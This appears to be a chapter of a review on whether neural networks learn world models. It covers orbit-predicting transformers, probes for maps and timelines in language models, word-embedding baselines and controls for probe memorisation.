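1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The researchers call a poor map a "deal breaker", since a network must recover distances to compute the force. But they measured the map only where tokens enter the network. Later layers can compute a better map, and the transformer's accurate forecasts suggest that they do.

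Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors accumulated when a transformer continued from its own forecasts, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this problem. With the best settings for each method, the transformers without bins predicted more accurately than those with bins at every dataset size they tried.

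With 100 past positions as context for each forecast, these transformers still did not represent the force precisely. The researchers therefore reduced the context to the two positions that Newton's recipe requires. They then used linear probes to look for the force and the properties of the ellipse, including its dimensions and a vector pointing to the planet's closest approach. The table shows approximate R² values.

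| Quantity read from the activations | Context of 100 | Context of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the ellipse | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Force | 0.9 | 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the transformer with the long context Keplerian and the one with the short context Newtonian. The Keplerian transformer predicted better, which they attribute to its being more robust to noise. Fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out their errors, while two noisy positions give only a rough estimate of the velocity. So the transformer that represented the force more precisely made worse predictions, contrary to the idea that better prediction brings a network closer to the underlying law.

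The task itself helps explain the 0.999 for the short context. In Newton's recipe, the next position equals a straight-line continuation of the last two positions plus a term proportional to the force. A network that sees only these two positions and predicts the third accurately must compute something very close to that term. A weighted sum of the forecast and the two inputs then gives the force, at least when the time steps are short. The researchers obtained a Newtonian representation by removing the information that the alternative requires.

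### Reading the force from a frozen network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test was flawed because fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer, but froze the network after training and fitted a linear probe to its activations.

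On 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range, such as different star masses, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force and an average error of 24.5 per cent. A linear probe on the raw coordinates had a correlation of only 0.45. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05 and the average error was 81.5 per cent. On Jupiter's orbit, the fine-tuned network's forces had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

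The force was hard to read linearly in the early layers and easiest to read late in the network. This weakens Liu and colleagues' claim that a poor map of the input tokens rules out a representation of the force, because the later layers evidently make up for much of what the map lacks.

Internò and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning had changed the network. Activations in the deeper layers no longer resembled the original network's. Among the neurons that had changed most, the strongest correlations with a planet's speed and its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could reduce its error on that data without a general rule.

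The evidence for Newton's law itself is weaker than the evidence for a readable force. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's readings was 0.1/r² plus a complicated sine term. Under another candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gravity would grow stronger as a planet moves away. The correlation of 0.91 means that the readings rise and fall with the true force, but many formulas other than the inverse square would also produce such a correlation.

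The comparison with raw coordinates also establishes little, because force is not a linear function of position, so a linear probe on the coordinates was bound to do badly. The published orbit comparison includes neither an untrained network nor a nonlinear function of the raw positions, and either might also have produced a good readout. The researchers also chose the layer that did best on the same 50 test sets, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on fresh data.

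### Can fine-tuning measure what a network has learned?

The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 has causes besides the choice between probing and fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues trained their probe on 10,000 varied trajectories, but fine-tuned the network on data with a single star mass. They also report fine-tuning with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) of 0.001, five times the 0.0002 that Vafa and colleagues found best after trying rates up to 0.0005. The higher rate could by itself have caused some of the damage.

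Narrow data also cannot explain every failure that Vafa and colleagues reported. The five false formulas came from 9,000 systems whose stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. Fine-tuning may have damaged the network in that case too, but it would have to be for some other reason.

Internò and colleagues ran three further tests on simulations of gas in and around stars, using networks trained to predict the next state of the gas. They compared linear probes with full fine-tuning as ways to read the gas's total internal energy from the networks. In a turbulent layer of gas, the correlations were 0.83 for the probe and 0.81 after fine-tuning. In the outer layers of a red supergiant, the average errors were 18.2 per cent for the probe and 21.1 per cent after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not cause anything like the collapse in the orbit experiment in either case, so it does not always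 destroy what a network has learned.

The supernova test shows the opposite risk. None of the networks predicted the explosion well, and the linear probe's error was about 140 per cent, which suggests that they had learned little about the energy. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, with a spread just as large, and raised the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.71. The labels had apparently taught the network something it had not learned from prediction. Fine-tuning an untrained copy on the same labels, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello, would show how much of a good result comes from the earlier training.

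The gas tests are useful for comparing methods but provide little evidence that networks discover physical laws. In the turbulent layer, the internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. Symbolic regression returned 1.48 times the pressure, so the activations still contained a quantity the researchers had put in. A linear readout of the raw inputs did much worse, with a correlation of 0.32, but it had a separate weight for every value at every grid point. The probe on the activations used the same weights everywhere. If the raw readout had also used the same weights everywhere, a single weight of 1.5 on the pressure would have come close to the answer.

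A later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to fine-tuning as a measure. The researchers trained several versions of the orbit transformer, then fine-tuned each with the same numbers of force labels and updates. They scored the direction of the predicted force by the cosine of the angle between it and the true force, so 1 means the predicted force points straight at the star and 0 means it points at right angles to that direction.

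The plain version averaged 0.337. A version that predicts movement relative to the star, with an extra training objective for how a planet's representation changes over time, averaged 0.544. Without further fine-tuning, it also scored higher on more elongated orbits (0.508 against 0.308) and when the star's mass was doubled (0.413 against 0.271). The earlier training should not have made such a difference if fine-tuning simply overwrote the network. However, these scores come from a single training run of each version, and even the better score is low for a task in which the correct answer always points at the star.

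Under ordinary conditions, the version with the best force directions had more than twice the squared error on future positions of a version that computes how each body's movement depends on the positions and movements of the others. Christou and colleagues found that training the plain version to report angular momentum improved its forecasts on average. Angular momentum stays constant under any force directed at the star, however that force varies with distance, so this improvement is not evidence that the model learned the inverse-square law.

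### Why a readable force does not show that the model uses Newton's recipe

A network that uses Kepler's recipe already has nearly everything needed to work out the force. Kepler's third law links the size of an orbit to its period T, and in Newton's terms it gives

GM = 4π²a³ / T²

Jupiter's semi-major axis a is 5.2 AU and its period T is 11.86 years, so GM is about 39.5 AU³/year². Dividing by the square of Jupiter's distance from the Sun gives an acceleration of about 1.46 AU/year². This calculation uses only the orbit and the current position, and multiplying the result by the planet's mass would give the force. A probe could therefore find the acceleration in a network that never uses it to make predictions.

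The reverse also holds. A planet's distance r and speed v determine the size of its ellipse through

1/a = 2/r − v²/GM

and adding the directions fixes its shape and orientation. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* (2026) derives each description from the other geometrically, as Newton did in the *Principia*. An ellipse that a probe finds in a network is therefore no evidence against Newton's recipe.

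Liu and colleagues' data make the two recipes even harder to tell apart. GM is 1 in all their simulations, so a planet's current position alone determines its acceleration, and both of their transformers receive that position. The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 reflects how directly the force can be read from the activations, which is weak evidence about how the network makes its forecast. A transformer with a long context might use neither recipe. Every trajectory in these simulations lasts longer than one orbit, so towards the end a network could partly copy the planet's previous orbit.

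The three sets of results are largely compatible if we set aside the conclusions drawn from them. Vafa and colleagues measured what a network does with a few force labels when all its parameters can change. Liu and colleagues measured how well linear probes can read each description in different contexts, and Internò and colleagues measured how well the force can be read from an ordinary transformer on unfamiliar orbits. A network's activations may well contain a readable force that the network does not rely on when it learns a new task, much as Othello models have a readable board that they do not use by default.

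Two stronger conclusions do not follow from these results. Vafa and colleagues infer that the transformer has learned piecemeal heuristics instead of a compact world model, but some of its errors may come from the fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues infer that "the core physical laws are already emerging" in ordinary networks, but their probe would also succeed on a network that only fits ellipses. Internò and colleagues do have good evidence for the claim that the force is decodable, but none of the three studies tests whether the network uses the force to predict orbits.

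### Experiments that could separate the recipes

More orbits of the same kind would not help, because both recipes predict them equally well. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, analyse a similar problem, in which two laws of force produce the same observations. A planet circling a star at distance 1 and speed 1 follows the same path under an inverse-square force as under a force proportional to distance, in units where both forces equal 1 at that distance. Even an endless, error-free recording of the orbit could not show which force is acting.

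The two laws give different predictions if the planet starts from rest at distance 2. Its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the law in which force grows with distance. After 0.4 time units, the planet's distance from the star differs by about 0.14 between the two laws, which repeated measurements can detect despite noise. The ellipses in the orbit studies do rule out the force that grows with distance, because that force would put the star at the centre of the ellipse instead of at a focus. But we can tell recipes apart only in a situation where they disagree, as Yuan and Liu show for laws.

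One such situation is a sudden push. Suppose a planet is moving in the same circle at speed 1, with GM equal to 1, and a push in its direction of travel raises its speed to 1.2. Newton's recipe needs only the planet's new position and velocity, and predicts that it will swing out to a distance of about 2.57. An ellipse fitted to the previous 100 positions would keep the planet near distance 1 until it included enough new positions. The gravitational force is the same just before and just after the push because the planet is still in the same place, so a force probe would miss the difference between the two methods' forecasts.

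If a transformer with a long context predicted the new path after only two positions, that would be strong evidence that it computes each step from the current state. A failure would be weaker evidence against this, because no training orbit included a push, and even a network that normally uses Newton's law might predict poorly on such an unfamiliar sequence. Researchers could instead train on systems in which planets noticeably disturb one another and test on new combinations of masses and distances. Predictions based on a fixed ellipse would become less accurate over time in these systems, but a network using Newton's law could still predict the paths by adding up the pulls from all the bodies.

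The most direct test is to intervene on the activations. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) includes such a test for a taxi model like those trained on Manhattan routes, and reports that editing the model's internal position made it choose the correct move from the new intersection in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for edits with random intersections.

Researchers could change the part of the activations that represents the force and leave position and velocity as they are. If the network uses Newton's law, changing the acceleration by 0.5 should move the next position by about 0.02, given the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used. If the network instead continues an ellipse, this edit should have little effect, while changing the represented ellipse should move the forecast onto a different curve. Edits of equal size in unrelated directions would show whether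 the network is responding to the force or to any disturbance of that size.

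## Calendars, timelines and maps inside language models

Dates and places are the closest thing in ordinary text to the known states of a board game, because anyone can look up when a person died or where a city is. Researchers can therefore check the dates and locations they decode from a language model against an almanac or an atlas. But a map found inside the model could reflect the Earth's geography or which words people tend to use together.

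### What researchers found

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. They also fitted probes for places within the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of dates. The table shows the R² on names held out of the fitting.

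| What the probe reads | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
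| Date of *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The readings improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name made the readings clearly worse. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a model of how the world changes.

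The days of the week, like the months, form a ring. Engels and colleagues found it in Mistral 7B, in the two directions along which the activations for those words vary most. Models do not seem to develop such rings in order to do calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has them but cannot do the sums, and Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers instead of moving around its ring. If Llama did use the ring, crossing from December to January would be no harder than any other step. But Feucht and colleagues found that it answered every month question correctly if the total stayed within the year, as in "three months after June", and only 55 per cent of those that ran past December.

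In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) examined the activations of the smallest version of GPT-2 for the years 1900 to 1999. They isolated the part related to years with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

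The distances were another matter. Recent years were further apart on the curve than early ones, and the spacing fitted a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release:

position = log(2019 − year)

On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up about 4.6 times as much of the curve as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Distances along the curve correlated with distances on this scale at 0.99. Modell and colleagues tried the formula after equal spacing had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a correct advance prediction would be. They found a better match with the calendar in a different kind of model, an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors. In that model, the days of the year formed a loop, and distances along it correlated with the number of days between dates at 0.97.

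### How word counts produce a ring

These shapes could come from how often pairs of words appear near each other, which is much simpler than an understanding of time. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shapes from these co-occurrence statistics.

Their theory concerns word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. Methods such as word2vec learn these lists from co-occurrence alone. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j as a nearby pair, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ the frequencies of the two words. Karkada and colleagues put the counts into a table with one row and one column per word:

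Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they appear together three times as often.

Earlier work had shown that methods like word2vec approximately store the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. An embedding with 300 coordinates keeps the 300 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, because these reproduce the table most closely.

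Now take only the twelve months, and suppose that the excess co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. January and March then have the same entry as June and August. If c₁ is the entry for neighbouring months, c₂ for months two apart, and so on, January's row reads

c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, c₅, c₄, c₃, c₂, c₁

February's row is January's row shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call a table circulant when every row shifts the previous one in this way, and the eigenvectors of every circulant table are waves.

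To see this, give month j the value cos(30°·k·j), where k is a whole number, and multiply this list by the table. Each month's result is a sum over its neighbours on both sides. The months d steps before and d steps after have the same weight, so the sine terms cancel, and the result is the original list multiplied by

λₖ = c₀ + 2[c₁ cos(30°k) + c₂ cos(60°k) + … + c₅ cos(150°k)] + c₆ cos(180°k)

The same calculation works for sin(30°·k·j), with the same eigenvalue. For k = 1, the cosine and sine together put month j at (cos 30°j, sin 30°j), multiplied by some radius. Engels and colleagues had to build this circle into their probe, but here it follows from the counts.

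If the months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the distance between two months d steps apart is 2 sin(15°d). The distance is 0.52 for neighbouring months, 1.41 for months three steps apart, and 2 for opposite months, such as January and July. December and January are also 0.52 apart, although the numbers 12 and 1 are far from each other.

Higher values of k add ripples. The wave with k = 2 completes two cycles a year, so it gives January and July the same value. Its strength depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. If c₀ is 1 and each further month of separation halves the entry, the eigenvalues for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61, so the second wave is about 70 per cent as large as the first. A plot of the two leading directions shows a clean ring, but adding a third shows that the ring bends up and down like the edge of a saddle. Modell and colleagues saw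 this kind of bending when they plotted Mistral's months and weekdays in three dimensions.

For the months to appear in calendar order, co-occurrence must fall as the interval between them grows; symmetry alone is not enough. If each month appeared mostly with the month half a year away, the wave with k = 2 would dominate, and January and July would have the same position.

Karkada and colleagues checked the assumptions on English Wikipedia, using 2.7 billion words and a vocabulary of 25,000. The entries for pairs of months depended mainly on the interval and fell roughly exponentially. The predicted ring matched both the embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. "May" was an exception in the embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the main directions. In Gemma, the prompt "The month of the year is May"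 makes the meaning clear, and the distortion fades from layer to layer. The proof applies only to word embeddings, so the evidence that the theory extends to language models is this kind of match.

### Timelines and maps

Years do not repeat in a cycle, so their co-occurrence table is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues could still solve for its eigenvectors by assuming that co-occurrence falls exponentially as years get further apart. The eigenvectors are again waves, but they do not complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave rises from one end of the timeline to the other, and the next one has a single bend. Plotted against each other, these two waves trace a horseshoe, and the faster waves add smaller ripples in other dimensions.

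This also explains how a linear probe can read a straight timeline from such a bent curve. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. If the probe uses r waves, the theory predicts a squared error proportional to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where the waves are divided between two dimensions.

The theory does not fit the years in GPT-2 perfectly. If co-occurrence depended only on the interval between two years, a ten-year gap would be equally long everywhere on the curve, but Modell and colleagues found that it was not. The two studies used different models and different ways of isolating the years, so they do not directly contradict each other. But people presumably write more, and in more detail, about the recent past, which would make co-occurrence depend on the years themselves as well as the interval.

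For maps, the researchers assumed that the co-occurrence of two US states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres. They calculated the leading eigenvectors for the 48 contiguous states and used the values to colour a map. The colours changed gradually across the country, and maps made from word embeddings and from Gemma looked similar. This is weaker evidence than the ring of months, because the researchers chose the constants and compared the maps by eye. They also left out Gemma's first direction, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

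### A ring without any pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring comes only from sentences that name two months, such as "from January to March". In the main test, they set every pair of months in the table to the value expected by chance, then computed embeddings with 1,000 coordinates. The months still formed a ring in the correct order. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the main test edited the table instead.

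The order of the months came from the other words in the vocabulary. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the ring, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

In the simplest version of the theory, the ring depends on compression. An embedding with enough coordinates to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the edited entries, and the ring would disappear. With only 1,000 coordinates for 25,000 words, the embedding keeps the patterns that many words share, and these patterns place the months in a ring.

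Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Suppose each word i has a favourite time tᵢ, so that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. If words occur independently of one another at any given time of year, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

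where K depends only on the interval between the two favourite times. For example, if g is a cosine wave with height 0.8, K is a cosine wave with height 0.32. Two words that peak at the same time then appear together 32 per cent more often than chance, and two words that peak half a year apart 32 per cent less often. The symmetry is now a consequence of the hidden variable and no longer has to be assumed. The leading eigenvalues also grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for months hardly affects them.

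This is a good reply to the objection that the ring only reflects phrases about months. The embedding recovers a common cause that no single pair of words reveals, and this cause is a fact about the world, since people ski when there is snow. Goodfire cites the study to support its claim that networks reproduce the structure of the world. But the same mathematics would produce a ring for a cycle that exists only in text. If newspapers printed recipes on Wednesdays and film reviews on Fridays, food words and film words would fall on a ring of weekdays, even though food and film themselves follow no weekly cycle.

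A word embedding cannot calculate with months or keep track of what month it is in a story. If it has the same ring of months as a language model, finding the ring in the language model is weak evidence that the language model represents how the world works.

### How much of the map comes from word associations?

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the same idea on Gurnee and Tegmark's data by replacing Llama's activations with word embeddings. For names of several words, he averaged the words' embeddings. He also used vectors for Wikipedia articles instead of words, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas have separate vectors. The table compares both kinds of vector with Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, on the places and people for which article vectors exist.

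| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word embeddings | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia word embeddings | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

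Word associations therefore explain much of what probes had found. For example, the names of eastern places have embeddings close to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are close to "ucla" and "purdue". Together, these associations help a probe estimate a place's coordinates, even though none of the words is itself a coordinate.

Barenholtz emphasises that the article vectors match Pythia on R² for places, but Pythia's median error is about half as large. Some of Pythia's errors must therefore be very large, which lowers its R² sharply. Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors also have an advantage, because each is already matched to the correct place, while a language model must work out which place a name refers to. The article vectors show that word associations can be enough to produce such a map, but not that Llama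 or Pythia builds its map this way.

R² is also a poor measure of whether a model contains a map. Guessing that every place is at the average location of its country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama. Gurnee and Tegmark had already noted that if a model had a separate direction for each country, a probe could multiply each one by that country's latitude and add up the results. The geography would then come from the probe, since the model would contain only a list of countries.

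Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Chance would give 50 per cent. For Llama-2-70B, the share rose from 7 to 16 per cent when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from others but not in the right spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence for a real map.

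When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of numbers did worse than guessing the missing continent's average coordinates. This failure seems less damaging than it sounds, because if the map consists of waves, as Karkada and colleagues propose, a weighted sum that fits four continents will usually go wrong on the fifth, even if the map is perfectly orderly.

The order of places within a country is a better test, because knowing the country doesn't help predict it. With the ordinary probes, the correlation between true and predicted latitude within countries was 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe, both of which Barenholtz calls poor. But when he removed everything in Llama's activations that a linear function of the country could predict, and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the correlation rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the word embeddings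 could explain, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama therefore has a rough map within countries that goes beyond simple embeddings, although subtler word associations could still be its source. For historical figures, the correlation within centuries never rose above 0.14.

The baseline matters just as much for claims about abstract things such as emotions. Barenholtz applied it to short stories, each written to convey one of twelve emotions without naming it. Averaged word embeddings identified the right emotion in 41 to 51 per cent of the stories, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. Decoding an emotion from a language model's activations therefore doesn't by itself show that the model represents more than the words associated with that emotion.

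### What word associations cannot track

An average of word embeddings ignores word order, so it fails when the order determines the facts. Suppose Sophia moves a key from the basket to the box and a photo from the basket to the bag. If the key goes into the bag and the photo into the box instead, the story contains the same words, so the average does not change.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested 48 people and a range of language models on stories like this. The simplest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest had four objects and four places. After each story, the models had to give a higher probability to a continuation in which the character picks up an object from its actual location than to one in which she picks it up from somewhere else. People chose between the two continuations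 directly and were right 79 per cent of the time.

Pythia with 70 million parameters was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The version with 410 million parameters reached the human level, and the one with 12 billion scored 89.6 per cent. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, made almost no mistakes, even on the hardest stories. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because people had only 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to respond.

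To see whether the models relied on typical locations, such as keys in drawers, the researchers replaced the objects with invented words like "kel" and "pothlard", or with unlikely ones like "volcano" and "justice". Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. Since nothing in the training text could link a pothlard to a drawer, the models must have taken its location from the story.

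The task may still be easier than it looks, because in several of the paper's example stories the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentioned. For example, a photo goes into a bag, and the wrong continuation takes it out of a drawer. A model could get these right just by assigning higher probability to places already mentioned. The harder examples use the object's earlier location as the wrong answer, so the model has to account for the move. Separate scores for the two kinds would show how much the smaller models track objects' locations.

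In earlier work with a more artificial task, researchers described moves between numbered boxes, and models with up to 175 billion parameters trained only on text failed completely. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that the format made the task unnecessarily hard, but they measured only outputs, so they cannot say which method the models use.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, generated their own arrangements of objects, used probes to decode the positions from the models' internal representations, and intervened on those representations. They concluded that language models encode physical space linearly. An invented arrangement is a better test than the location of Paris, because the words that usually appear near an object's name do not determine where the object is in the arrangement.

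### When the text is wrong about the world

We can tell whether a language model reflects the world or its training text only where the two differ. We can't use the ring of months to decide, because the months follow the same cycle in both.

Calendar years are equally long, but GPT-2 places recent years further apart than earlier ones. In Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which the researchers attribute to the large number of articles about those years. Gemma's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar because it splits years into single digits, a distortion that comes from neither history nor writing habits.

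Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, whom Gurnee and Tegmark cite, reported in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Because Tolkien invented Middle-earth, a map recovered from the text shows that the text describes places consistently, but not that the places exist.

The geometry follows the text in all these cases, but none of them shows what happens when most of the text is mistaken and the truth can be worked out from the rest. Training also rewards a model for predicting the mistakes people make, so it may need to represent both where a town is and where people think it is. A probe fitted to correct coordinates might find the actual location and miss the believed one.

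Reno is one natural test case, because it lies further west than Los Angeles although Nevada as a whole lies east of California. A model that places cities mainly by their state would put Reno too far east. The test is imperfect because people often mention this fact, so a model could have memorised it without having a map.

An invented country would allow a stricter test. Researchers could write thousands of short texts in which most authors say that a town lies north of a river, but the travel times and directions only make sense if it lies to the south. They would train one network on these texts and another on a version in which all authors are right, then fit a probe to the other towns and apply it to this one. Word embeddings trained on the same texts would show where simple associations place the town. If the embeddings placed it in the north and the first network placed it in the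 south, that network would have used the travel details to correct the false claims. If both placed it in the north, the network's map would reflect what most authors say about the town's location.

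## How easily a probe finds a match

The maps and timelines in language models all came from fitted probes, and a fitted probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about places or dates. Suppose a researcher runs the names of 50 cities through a model with 4,096 activations per layer, as in Llama-2-7B, and wants to read off each city's latitude. A linear probe has one weight per activation, so it has to satisfy 50 equations, one for each city:

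w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ = latitude

With 4,096 unknowns and only 50 equations, there are infinitely many exact solutions whatever values the probe has to predict, unless one city's activations happen to be a weighted sum of the others'. The probe would fit the cities' telephone codes just as perfectly, even on an untrained network.

A researcher can tell whether the probe has found anything only by testing it on cities left out of the fitting. But 50 cities may be too few to find a map that is really there. Suppose latitude is an exact weighted sum of 4,096 activations, which vary equally in all directions. Of the solutions that fit the 50 cities exactly, researchers usually choose the one with the smallest weights. It would explain only about 1.2 per cent (50/4,096) of the variation in latitude among new cities. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which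 makes the task easier.

Gurnee and Tegmark had data on almost 40,000 places, but still warn that probes of this size can memorise a lot, so they also fitted probes with a hundredth to a thousandth as many parameters, using only the directions in which the activations vary most. As they added directions, the probes got the order of places right well before the coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the model represents location in its own coordinates and that the probe needs the extra parameters to convert these into degrees.

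There are only twelve months, so few can be held out to test the probe. Engels and colleagues limited their probe to five directions, which makes accidental fits less likely but still possible. If we treat each month as one point, five random directions would on average explain 5/11, or about 45 per cent, of the variation around the circle.

### Holding out whole regions

A random split makes the test too easy when nearby places share features. For example, if there are ten countries with five cities each and ten cities are held out at random, each held-out city has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of having at least one other city from its country in the training set. A probe can then place the held-out city near the others in its country using only features that identify the country.

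Holding out a whole country removes this shortcut, and how much the error then rises depends on the kind of data. Gurnee and Tegmark use a measure of error on which chance is 50 per cent. Leaving out a New York borough raised Llama-2-70B's error for places in it from 26 to 43 per cent, while leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 11.5 to 11.9 per cent. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because most centuries lie between two others that share some of their vocabulary, so the probe can interpolate.

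The same problem affects countries, since a probe trained without Portugal may still have been trained on Spain. The held-out region should therefore be wider than the distance over which places share features, although a very large one forces the probe to extrapolate. Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole types of place, such as natural landmarks, to check whether the probe was combining one latitude direction for cities with another for lakes. The error rose only from 11 to 15 per cent, so most of what the probe had found applied across types of place.

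### Labels that mean nothing

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and using it wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising what goes with them. They define

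selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points better on the real labels but much better at memorising the random ones. With only ten hidden units, it still scored 97.2 on the real labels, but its score on the random ones fell to 80.6.

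Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict parts of speech even if the probe uses no information about grammar.

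Control tasks, which give each word a random label, remain a standard check, and the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a baseline for probes. But they test only whether a probe can memorise a label for each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The activations contain each word's identity, so a high control score need not come from the probe alone.

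A control works better when it reproduces the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than the control with shuffled labels for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B.

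Both controls would work for maps. Researchers could move each country to a random point on the globe and give that point's coordinates to all its cities. A probe that fits this false map as well as the real one may be detecting only which country each city is in. Researchers could also shuffle the true coordinates among cities in the same country. If a probe fits the true coordinates better than the shuffled ones, the difference would have to come from information about where cities lie within their countries.

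### How many bits the labels cost

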